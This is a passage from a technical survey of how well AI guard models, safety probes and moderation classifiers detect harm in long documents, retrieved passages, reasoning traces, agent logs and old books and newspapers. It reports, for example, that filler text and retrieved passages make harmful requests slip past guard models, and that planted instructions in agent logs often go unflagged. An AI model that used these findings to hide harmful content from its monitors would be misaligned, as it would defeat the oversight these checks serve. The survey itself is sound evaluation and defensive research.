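Majhi and colleagues built a cascade, a system that sends only its uncertain cases to a larger model. In the Gemini system, the probe has two thresholds. It clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. The probe needs very little extra computation because Gemini has already computed the activations.

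Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had a weighted test error of 2.04%, and a cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower error at about one fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report that the best cascade sent 8% of prompts to Flash, but the figure in an appendix is about 3%. The cascade's accuracy advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap widely and the published curve comes from trying many thresholds on the test data, but its cost saving is much clearer.

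A cascade can still fail on long documents in two ways. If the probe's averaging dilutes a harmful passage too much, the document scores like a harmless one, and the language model may never receive it. Majhi and colleagues' cascade had a similar weakness with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The language model may also perform badly on long inputs. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models tested, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, whereas Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the long attacks than on the short ones. All three are 2025 models, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

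### Guard models on diluted text

Guard models have no explicit pooling formula, but they can also miss a harmful passage in a long document. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded short prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks with Wikipedia text, producing texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that seven of these models caught.

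| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The share of harmful texts that models caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, across all models and settings, while the share of safe texts they correctly cleared fell by only 1.3 points. WildGuard's sharp drop is partly a formatting failure, since about 40% of its outputs on the longest texts were unreadable and counted as errors.

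As texts got longer, the share of safe texts that Llama Guard 3 flagged fell from 7.9% to 1.8%, so its verdicts had shifted towards "safe". A lower threshold would catch some of the unsafe texts it missed, but probably not most. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread for safe and unsafe texts, a threshold that restored the 7.9% false positive rate would catch only about 36% of the longest unsafe texts, compared with 66% of the shortest.

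To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also made long texts by repeating the unsafe text. Averaged over the 13 models, the share of unsafe texts caught fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with repetition and from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia filler. Length alone reduced detection, but dilution reduced it more. Documents that a system retrieves and adds to a prompt can dilute a request in the same way.

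Another test ran six of the models on texts of about 8,000 words or more. The models flagged 47.8% of the unsafe texts when the full text was visible and 70.2% when the filler was masked. When the researchers instead left only an equal amount of filler visible, the models flagged 24.0%, so some of the apparent detections in the full texts probably had little to do with the harmful passage.

### Checking a document in pieces

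The obvious remedy is to run the guard model on each piece of a document. Chen and colleagues divided texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged a text if the model flagged any piece. A version that adjusted the size of the pieces to the text's length raised the average F1 score of six guard models from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised their average false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%.

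That increase is smaller than the one calculated for independent errors, but the test favoured the method. Before building the texts, the researchers discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several guard models flagged, to make sure the filler was harmless. This also removed many of the passages most likely to cause false alarms. A newspaper archive or a crime novel would still contain such passages.

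A small experiment on real documents, though not harmful ones, found a larger drawback to chunking. In *Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban System Management* (2025), language models judged whether ten papers met various technical criteria. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, found more of the true matches when they read the papers in chunks, but they correctly rejected only 48% and 45% of the cases in which a paper did not meet a criterion.

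### Asking a language model to find the sentences

A reviewer also needs to know where in a document the harm is. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave language models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. They drew the sentences at random from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They tested small versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main tests used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and Qwen and Mistral were also tested on inputs of up to 30,000 tokens.

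When Llama classified the toxic comments one at a time, it caught 98% of the harmful ones, but only 28% of its flags were correct. With long lists, it caught a smaller share and estimated the number of harmful sentences more accurately, but it often flagged the wrong ones. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the harmful passages.

The researchers then kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. All three models caught fewer of the harmful sentences as the lists grew. Precision also fell, partly because harmful sentences became rarer. At a fixed length, the models caught a larger share of the harmful sentences when these made up more of the input. Macro-F1 was usually best when about a quarter of the text was harmful. It levelled off or fell at one half because the models wrongly flagged more harmless sentences.

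The effect of position was less consistent. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third and worst when they were in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two datasets. In Chen and colleagues' test, guard models that checked prompts did better with harmful text at either end than in the middle, and the gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 at about 16,000. The tasks may explain the difference, since the guard models gave one verdict on the whole text instead of a list of sentences. An operator can't assume that every classifier is weakest in the same part of a document.

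The lowest share of harmful text in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's experiments was 5%. In a 6,000-token prompt, that is about ten harmful sentences, so the experiments did not cover long documents with only one harmful paragraph.

### The limits of stitched-together texts

All three of these harm-detection studies used artificial long texts. This let the researchers control length, position and the amount of harm, but Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that their lists lack the coherence of real documents. They suggest that this may make the task easier, because a model does not have to follow a narrative. A chat request pasted into an encyclopedia article or a code repository may also stand out by its style, unlike a threat in a novel's dialogue.

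The choice of filler also affects the results. Chen and colleagues put the same 800 texts into conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia articles. At 256 words, six guard models caught an average of 68.7% of the unsafe texts in conversations and 83.7% in code. At 32,768 words, they caught 27.3% and 49.0%. Detection was about 2 to 4 points higher with filler on the same topic as the unsafe text than with random filler. Real documents usually stay on a topic, so tests with random filler may somewhat exaggerate the drop in detection.

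Testing with stitched texts also means assuming that a passage keeps its label in its new surroundings. That assumption is reasonable when a user adds a million tokens of code to a request for help with an attack. It is less clearly reasonable when a harmful question appears in the middle of an encyclopedia article, where a reader might take it for a quotation. A guard model that clears such a text may be applying a different rule about quoted material rather than missing the passage. Annotators would have to label the complete documents to find out.

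None of these tests covers harm spread too thinly for any single passage to be flagged, such as persistent hostility towards a group throughout a book. If this harm raises the score of each of a book's 1,000 passages by 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores are independent, the book's mean score will be more than six of its own standard deviations above normal. A mean-based classifier could easily detect that. The highest passage score would typically rise by only 0.2, too little to distinguish the book from many harmless ones. The pooling rule that works best for one hidden request could therefore be the wrong choice for this kind of document.

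## The same request in a retrieved-document prompt, a conversation or an agent log

A guard model may change its verdict on a request after far smaller additions than thousands of words of filler. Paired tests measure this directly, because each request serves as its own comparison:

1. Take a request with a known label, such as a question about how to steal a car.
2. Run the guard model on the request alone and record its verdict.
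3. Add text that should leave the correct label unchanged, such as an encyclopedia passage, and run the guard model again.
4. Count a flip if the two verdicts differ.

The flip rate is the share of requests that flip. The request, the definition of harm and the share of harmful items are the same in both runs, so none of them can explain a flip.

A flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so the flip rate is not an error rate. Suppose a guard model misses 200 of 1,000 harmful requests, and added text flips its verdict on 100 of the 1,000. If 70 flips go from "unsafe" to "safe" and 30 go the other way, the model now misses 240 requests, or 24% instead of 20%. If the flips split evenly, the miss rate stays at 20% even though a tenth of the verdicts have changed.

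### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a paired test on retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a program searches a document collection and sends the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. For each question, they searched English Wikipedia by keyword and added the five best-matching passages, each at least 1,000 characters long. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guard models.

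The passages flipped an average of 10.9% of the verdicts on the questions, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. On average, 72% of a model's flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 points. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, 24%, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse, so its miss rate must have risen by about 19 points (24% × (0.90 − 0.10)).

She and colleagues also tested the guard models on 54,179 answers, which eight language models wrote with the passages in view. Each guard model judged every answer twice, once with the question alone and once with the question and its passages. The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, and in 5 to 15% depending on the model. The answers had no labels, so the researchers read 30 flips per guard model. Of these 150 flips, 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, but the share was 80%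 for Llama Guard 4 and 33% for Llama Guard 3.

A guard model that was stable on questions was not always stable on answers. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest flip rate on questions and the highest on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on questions and the most stable on answers.

The passages mostly helped with harmless questions. She and colleagues tested 1,569 questions that only sound dangerous, taken from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but only a third of the changes were for the worse, and the false positive rate fell overall. Encyclopedia text apparently shifts the guard models towards "safe", whatever the question. The researchers suggest that the models may associate informative prose with harmless content, or may default to "safe" when a prompt is complicated.

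The passages must have changed which questions the models ranked as more harmful, as well as lowering scores. Lower scores alone can only cause flips from "unsafe" to "safe", but on harmful questions at least a tenth of every model's flips went the other way. A lower threshold could correct for a uniform drop in scores but not for a change in ranking. The shift toward "safe" was even weaker on answers. In a sample of 200 flips, which included answers to harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

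### The number and choice of passages

One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When GPT-oss-20B judged answers, for example, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. She et al. conclude that the length of the added text is unlikely to be the main cause.

The flip rate counts both new misses and corrections, though, and for two of the models the balance between them changed as passages were added. As the number of passages rose from one to ten, the share of flips that were new misses rather than corrections rose from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3. With one passage, new misses and corrections nearly cancelled out. In these two models, the first passage caused most of the flips, but the later ones caused most of the net increase in misses.

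The models flipped even when the added passages were irrelevant. With five random Wikipedia passages, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models flipped less often on questions than with retrieved passages, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often. On answers, random passages lowered the flip rates of four of the five models, but only by 1.4 to 2.6 points. Retrieving passages by meaning instead of keywords lowered the flip rates of all five models on questions and of four on answers. A substantial number of flips remained in every case.

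All of these passages came from Wikipedia. Text with a different tone, such as police reports or angry customer emails, might instead make "unsafe" verdicts more likely.

Two general remedies helped little. Allowing GPT-oss-120B to reason at greater length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. With the same setting, GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. The other remedy, an instruction to ignore any retrieved passages and judge only the question or the answer, lowered the flip rate of three models on questions and of all five on answers. But on questions it also raised the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five models.

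### Sending the guard model only the question

An operator could leave the retrieved passages out of the guard model's input. In the experiment by She and colleagues, the bare question was the baseline, so the model would have its baseline accuracy and no flips. The same applies when it judges an answer alongside the bare question. Leaving the passages out is easy in a retrieval system, where the program adds them itself and can keep a copy of the original question, but much harder when users paste documents into their own messages.

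A guard model that sees only the question can't detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a retrieved web page. It also can't interpret a request such as "carry out the second procedure described above". The chat model still reads the documents, and they can affect whether it refuses. An operator could check the passages and the answer separately, but harm can also come from the combination. For example, the question "Which of these would be hardest to detect?" and an article on toxicology are each harmless alone but can be harmful together.

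Some added text ought to change a verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses almost the same measure as the flip rate, but the added text is a short explanation of a term that is probably unfamiliar to the model, such as regional slang or a word coined after its training data ends. The correct label stays the same, but a model that got the verdict wrong because of the term should now get it right, so a flip rate of zero would be a bad sign.

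*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) offers some support for judging the query separately from the rest of the trace. The competition task was to classify multi-step traces as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on labelled traces had an F1 score of 0.834 in validation but 0.448 on the test data. The team then used Claude Sonnet to judge whether the original query was harmful, and a list of more than 100 text patterns to detect refusals in the trace. The system labelled a trace unsafe only if the query was harmful and the trace contained no refusal. This raised the test score to 0.640.

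Claude Sonnet is far more capable than the classifier it replaced, so separating the query from the trace may explain only part of the improvement. The rule also labels every trace that starts with a harmless query as safe, which is wrong when the agent later follows a planted instruction.

### One safety case in five formats

Another approach is to train a guard model on all the formats it will encounter. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets of prompts and responses, and uses a language model to turn each case into conversations, logs of a single agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. The resulting dataset has 8,482 texts, including 5,986 agent logs. The paper uses it to train Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model for prompts and responses.

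The training objective has three parts. The first rewards the model for labelling each text correctly. The second, contrastive learning, is meant to stop the model from relying on format. It makes the model's internal representations of two texts more similar if the texts come from the same case and have the same label, and less similar otherwise.

The third part trains calibration. It compares the model's confidence in its verdict on one text with the average probability it gives to the correct label on other versions of the same case. If the gap exceeds 0.05, the penalty is the square of the excess, multiplied by 0.2 for overconfidence or 0.1 for underconfidence. For example, if the model is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label a probability of only 70% in the conversation version, the excess is 0.20 and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008. If the two figures were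 reversed, the penalty would be 0.004.

Pham and colleagues tested the model on three benchmarks. *ATBench* (2026) contains long agent logs in a format the model was not trained on. PolicyGuardBench pairs agent logs with a written policy, and DynaBench does the same with other interactions, so the correct label in both depends on the policy. They compared the model with others, including the guard model for agent logs from *AgentDoG* (2026) and PolicyGuard, which was built to detect policy violations.

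Each cell in the table gives the F1 score and then the expected calibration error, both out of 100. To calculate this error, the researchers grouped verdicts by stated confidence, measured the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and averaged the gaps. A lower calibration error is better.

| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
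| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 / 38.9 | 59.5 / 32.3 | 13.2 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 / 33.6 | 60.6 / 46.3 | 65.9 / 44.7 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 / not available | 81.8 / not available | 76.9 / not available |
| UniGuard 0.6B, first part of training only | 46.7 / 38.6 | 55.0 / 37.8 | 65.5 / 22.1 |
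| UniGuard 0.6B, all three parts | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |

Before this training, Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 9.8 on ATBench, so it probably caught only about one in twenty of the unsafe logs, unless most of its flags were wrong. The full training raised its F1 score by an average of 45 points across the three benchmarks. About 32 of these points came from ordinary training on the new agent logs and conversations, and about 13 came from contrastive learning. The calibration penalty hardly changed F1 but greatly reduced the calibration error.

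Better calibration matters if an operator sends uncertain cases to a reviewer. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold that required the model to decide at least 80% of cases itself on data like the training data. On the three benchmarks, the fully trained model still decided 73 to 78% of cases, while a version trained without the calibration penalty decided only 34 to 42%. The second model was more accurate on the cases it decided, presumably because they were easier, but it would have left more than half of all cases to reviewers.

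The training only slightly reduced performance on ordinary prompts and responses. Across eight tests, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points, and no score changed by much more than one point.

These results are weaker evidence about format than they appear. The model had already trained on agent logs, so only ATBench's way of recording them was new. On the other two benchmarks, the policy also changes what counts as a violation. F1 is also a poor measure of false alarms. If half the logs in a benchmark are unsafe, a program that flags every log gets an F1 of 66.7, about the same as UniGuard and GPT-5.2 on ATBench.

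The versions of a case also differ in more than format, so they don't form a strict paired test. The language model that wrote the logs was told to create a new safety case with an assigned failure, such as acting without approval. A log's label depends on what the agent does, so a harmful prompt can become a log in which the agent behaves well. Because the benchmarks are separate collections, their scores don't show how often the verdict on one case changes between formats.

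All the conversations and logs in the training data are synthetic, and Pham and colleagues warn that they may be simpler than real ones.

### Conversations and reasoning traces

Tests on synthetic text can overstate accuracy on human writing. According to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of about 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on conversations written by people. Other classifiers did better on the human-written conversations. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, and a classifier trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.919.

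*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares guard models on prompts, on language models' reasoning before they answer, and on their final answers. Four language models, two of them altered so that they rarely refuse, produced 5,000 sets of reasoning and answers from 1,993 prompts. The correct label can differ between the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. In one example, the reasoning describes ways to hide a banned spray from airport security, but the final answer refuses to help. The table gives F1 scores for five of the 18 guard models. The last row is a baseline calculated from the share of texts in each column labeled "unsafe".

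| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Flagging everything | 73 | 63 | 62 |

Fourteen of the 18 models did best on prompts and worst on reasoning traces. Part of the drop comes from the base rate, since 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 46% of the reasoning traces were. That difference alone lowers the score of a model that flags everything by about 10 points. WildGuard's score fell by almost 27 points, which is more than the base rate can explain. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so some of the apparent classifier errors may be labeling mistakes.

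### Agent logs

Most chat guard models have no standard way to read an agent log, so testers have to choose how to present it. In the *AgentDoG* tests, researchers split each log into pairs of a message and the agent's response, and labelled the log unsafe if the guard model flagged any response to the user. *ToolSafe* (2026) instead describes giving guard models the agent's history and next action as one block of JSON, a structured data format. *PASTABench* (2026) points out that checking each step separately makes it hard to detect risks that build up from individually harmless actions. For example, an agent might look up a customer's address, draft an email and send it, and the harm might be clear only from all three steps together.

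The test in *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a paired design. The researchers took logs in which an agent had completed its task correctly and used a program to introduce one fault at a chosen step. The 12 kinds of fault included planted instructions, leaked passwords, invented tool names and calls to outdated tools. They then asked 20 guard models and general language models to judge the logs.

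The table shows some results for a yes-or-no question with no list of risks. The figures for unsafe logs are averages over the 12 kinds of fault. They differ from the averages in the *TraceSafe* paper, which appear to include the harmless logs.

| Model | Unsafe logs flagged | Harmless logs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 7% | 99% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 4% | 99% |
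| GPT-oss-120B | 53% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 39% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 17% |

The three guard models cleared almost everything and several of the general models flagged almost everything, so neither kind was much use in this test. Definition shift explains part of the guard models' low detection rates, because an outdated tool or an invented tool name isn't harmful content under a chat guard model's rules. Llama Guard 3 flagged every log with one kind of fault, 35% of those with another, and at most 6% of those with each of the other ten.

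The form of the question also affected accuracy. Adding a list of risks to the yes-or-no question did not help Qwen3 14B, which then cleared only 10% of the harmless logs. But when it had to choose among broad categories of risk, it correctly classified 83% of the unsafe logs and 84% of the harmless ones. The type of log stayed the same, so format alone can't have caused the model's earlier false alarms.

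Chen, Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy on the logs correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. An operator therefore can't use a chat benchmark to choose a guard model for agent logs. Longer logs did not lower accuracy, and detection improved at later steps. The researchers attribute this to the models having more of the agent's behaviour to judge at later steps, instead of mostly descriptions of tools. In other tests, the added text was Wikipedia filler, which hid harmful passages instead of providing more evidence.

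Training guard models on agent logs can make them much more accurate on such logs. *BraveGuard* (2026) tested guard models on logs of agents operating a computer. When GPT-5.5 ran the agent, existing guard models classified 38.8% of the logs correctly on average, compared with 82.4% for guard models trained on generated logs. One of the trained models also outperformed several existing guard models on ATBench, which records actions and tool outputs differently.

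Agent logs vary so much that training on one collection may not help with another. In *DRAFT* (2026), a model trained on the AuraGen dataset gave almost the same verdict on every log in another dataset, ASSEBench. A model trained the same way on ASSEBench did well on R-Judge, whose logs and risks closely resemble ASSEBench's.

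## Moderation classifiers run on books, newspapers and web pages

Labelling whole books, newspapers or web crawls for harm takes a lot of reading, and few researchers have done it. Most studies of these document types instead run a classifier over a collection and report the flag rate, the share of texts it flags. The flag rate alone doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong.

### What a flag rate can show

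Let π be the share of texts that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. The flag rate *q* is then

*q* = π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*

The first term covers the harmful texts that the classifier catches, and the second covers its false alarms. A run over an unlabelled corpus measures the flag rate *q* and leaves the other three quantities unknown. If 5% of the texts in a corpus are harmful, a perfect classifier flags 5% of them all. A classifier that misses half of all harmful texts and raises no false alarms also flags 5% if 10% of the texts are harmful. So does a classifier with a false positive rate of 5% on a corpus with no harmful texts.

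The flag rate is more informative when someone knows roughly how much harmful material the corpus could contain. If a classifier flags 30% of a collection of cookbooks, and at most 1% of the books could be harmful, at least 29 of every 30 flags are false alarms.

Running another classifier on the same corpus also helps. If one flags 30% of the texts and the other 10%, they disagree on at least 20%. Under any single definition of harm, one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. The flag rates don't show which classifier made more of the mistakes.

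### Violence in news articles

AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Content Moderation*, ran seven models on about 223,000 unlabelled articles from the US news sections of five American outlets. These sections include crime reports. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 48.93% of the Fox News articles for violence, 47.80% of those from the Daily Beast, 38.15% from CNN, 25.34% from the Washington Times and 20.46% from Newsweek.

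The researchers suggest that outlets with lower flag rates may publish less violent material. They also point out that most of the models show similar rises and falls from year to year. The models are probably responding to something real in the articles, but it could be the number of crime reports in each outlet's US section. Different models can also make the same mistakes.

The table shows how the seven models classified the Newsweek articles. For the Gemini models, the violence column shows the "dangerous" category, which also includes other harm.

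| Model | Normal | Violence | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.3% | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 79.2% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.6% | 22.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 2.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.1% | 12.6% | 18.0% |

Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini must have disagreed on at least 52% of the articles, so under any single definition of inappropriate content, one or both mislabeled at least 26% of them. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would label the same articles.

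### Depicting violence and endorsing it

OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, so under that definition its model is correct to flag a news report of a shooting. The 48.93% flag rate for Fox News could even be too low if more than half of the articles mention a death or an injury.

Under a definition limited to threats, incitement and praise of violence, nearly all the flags would be false alarms. If at most 1% of CNN's articles themselves threaten or encourage violence, at least 97% of the model's violence flags on CNN are wrong. The run's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the definition of violence, and measuring it requires labels made under a stated definition.

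Llama Guard 3 has the opposite problem, a low flag rate, which AlDahoul and colleagues attribute to its training on conversations. That training may have left it unfamiliar with the structure of articles. But in another of their tests, it also classified 89% of tweets about physical violence as normal, although tweets are short and informal. OpenAI's model classified 23% of the same tweets as normal. Llama Guard's definition of violence seems a better explanation because, unlike OpenAI's, it doesn't cover mere descriptions of violence. The length of the articles may have lowered its flag rate further, as length did in the tests with Wikipedia filler.

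The right definition depends on the purpose. A company that wants to keep its advertisements away from reports of killings needs a classifier that detects depictions. Classifiers trained to detect toxic comments do this poorly. *Beyond Toxic* (Korotkova and Chung, 2023) tested three of them on social media captions labelled for unsuitability to advertisers, and none had an F1 score above 0.253.

For a storytelling program, Arif, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Kahaani*, had six language models screen 100 stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Human raters had judged 50 of the stories suitable for children and 50 unsuitable. The share of unsuitable stories that a model passed as suitable ranged from 9% for GPT-4o to 42% for Gemma 2 27B. These figures are rough, because 9% of 50 is 4.5 stories and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The paper also doesn't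 report how often the models rejected suitable stories, so a model that rejected every story would have had a perfect score on this measure.

### Old books and newspapers

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, wanted to filter Common Corpus, a large public-domain collection for training language models. Most of its texts are from the 18th and 19th centuries, and many come from scanned books and newspapers. The researchers first tried an existing toxicity classifier, trained on modern web text, and examined passages to which it gave very high scores. They print four examples:

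- a newspaper report of a man who cut his own throat and then his mother's (0.99 out of 1);
- a passage from the Bible about food and tithes (0.99);
- French inscriptions from church bells, mostly in capital letters and with garbled accents (0.97);
- a newspaper page with advice on managing men, an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the census.

Arnett and colleagues attribute the last result to a few words, including "army" and the phrase "fear, hate and strike". They also report that the classifier tended to give higher scores to texts with many capital letters.

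These examples are anecdotal. The researchers picked them from the top of the ranking and did not report a flag rate or an error rate for the classifier. In a collection of millions of passages, even a good classifier would give a few harmless ones very high scores.

The examples also don't show what caused the high scores. The bell inscriptions are in French, in capitals and full of garbled characters, and any of these could have raised the score. A paired test could separate these causes by scoring the text again in lower case, then with the accents repaired, then in English translation. Arnett and colleagues suspect that archaic language raised the score of the Bible passage, which they consider inoffensive. Yet the passage tells readers not to eat animals found dead but to give them to strangers or sell them to foreigners. Some annotators might call that bias against foreigners, which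 is one of the things the researchers wanted to detect.

They then built their own classifier, called Celadon, in five steps:

1. They ran a correction program on the scanned texts, which removed some of the scanning errors.
2. Annotators scored 15 passages from 0 to 3 in each of five categories, four kinds of bias and violence.
3. The researchers compared the scores of three language models with those of the annotators and chose Llama 3.1.
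4. Llama 3.1 scored two million passages in nine languages.
5. The researchers trained Celadon, a much smaller model, on about 641,000 of these passages, after discarding many of the harmless ones.

The researchers tested Celadon on another 133,000 passages that Llama 3.1 had scored. The table's middle column shows how often Llama 3.1 scored the training passages 0. A program that always answered 0 would be about that accurate if the test passages had a similar mix of scores. Weighted accuracy is the researchers' attempt to account for how rare the higher scores are.

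| Category | Celadon's accuracy | Training passages scored 0 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 92.7% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 87.8% | 72.9% |
| Ability | 98.5% | 97.9% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 63.8% | 74.5% |

Celadon's accuracy on the four kinds of bias is therefore only 0.6 to 5.3 points higher than the accuracy of always answering 0. Arnett and colleagues call the plain accuracy figures misleading. Violence has the lowest accuracy but the largest gain over that baseline, about 16 points.

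All these figures measure how closely Celadon's labels match Llama 3.1's. How well Llama 3.1's labels match human judgments is much less certain, since the human sample had only 15 passages. This uncertainty matters most for violence. The researchers' scale is meant to measure endorsement, so an objective account of violence should score 0 and a call for violence 3. But they found Llama 3.1 very sensitive to any description of violent events. Celadon may therefore have learned from Llama 3.1's labels to detect depictions of violence, which was one of the faults of the classifier it was meant to replace.

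The researchers limited the damage from such errors by not deleting any text based on Celadon's scores alone. If a passage's five scores add up to 7 or more, Llama 3.1 rewrites it to remove the toxic content, or returns it unchanged if it finds none. Passages with lower but still notable scores get a content warning. A crime report with a 3 for violence and 0 for everything else would stay in the collection with a warning attached. Celadon's advantage is speed. It scored 100,000 passages in five minutes on a single graphics processor, while Llama 3.1 took almost three and a half hours.

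### Scanning errors

Arnett and colleagues cite *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that scanning errors make toxicity classification less accurate. But the experiment they cite measured how robust word embeddings are to such errors, not how accurately toxicity is classified. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists.

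The texts were Caribbean newspapers, mostly from 1770 to the 1870s, which the researchers converted from scans to text with a standard program. One of the program's typical errors was reading the old long "s" as an "f", which turns "said" into "faid" and "suck", in a notice about a calf or a baby, into an obscenity.

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) explains that a program that divides text into tokens may give each misspelling of a word its own ID number, so a model has to learn the meaning of each one separately. Borenstein and colleagues collected 110 common misspellings and checked whether the correct word was among the five words whose embeddings were most similar to the misspelling's. It was for up to 64% of the misspellings when the tokens were whole words, and for 37 to 41% with byte-pair encoding, which can also split words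 into fragments.

Most current language models use fragments too, but they also take the surrounding words into account, which should help them recognise a misspelt word. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect harm classifiers to make more errors on scanned text, but it did not measure those errors. To measure them, researchers could correct a sample of pages by hand and run the classifiers on both versions.

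### Filtering web pages for training data

According to Arnett and colleagues, developers of language models use three main kinds of filter to remove harmful text from web crawls: lists of banned sites, lists of banned words, and classifiers. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms.

A word list flags the same words in every genre. Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "bitch" in a set of historical newspapers, and every one referred to a dog or another animal. Long texts are also more likely to contain a listed word, so the C4 rule would be more likely to remove a novel than a product listing. Such filters also remove more text from some groups than others. Arnett and colleagues cite a 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues among the evidence that blocking pornography also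 removes text about LGBTQ people and text in African American English.

The simple filters also miss harmful pages. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that toxic text remains in most training collections after developers have filtered them by web address and keyword.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that distinguish depicting harm from endorsing it. A "toxic" page promotes harm or gives instructions for it. A "topical" page, such as a news report or a guide to recovering from addiction, discusses harm without promoting it. All other pages are "safe". Each page is labelled separately for five kinds of harm.

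To test classifiers, the researchers used GPT-4o to reduce a million random web pages to about 50,000 that might involve harm. From these they selected pages on each kind of harm, added some unrelated ones, and had two experts label all 491 pages. The experts agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

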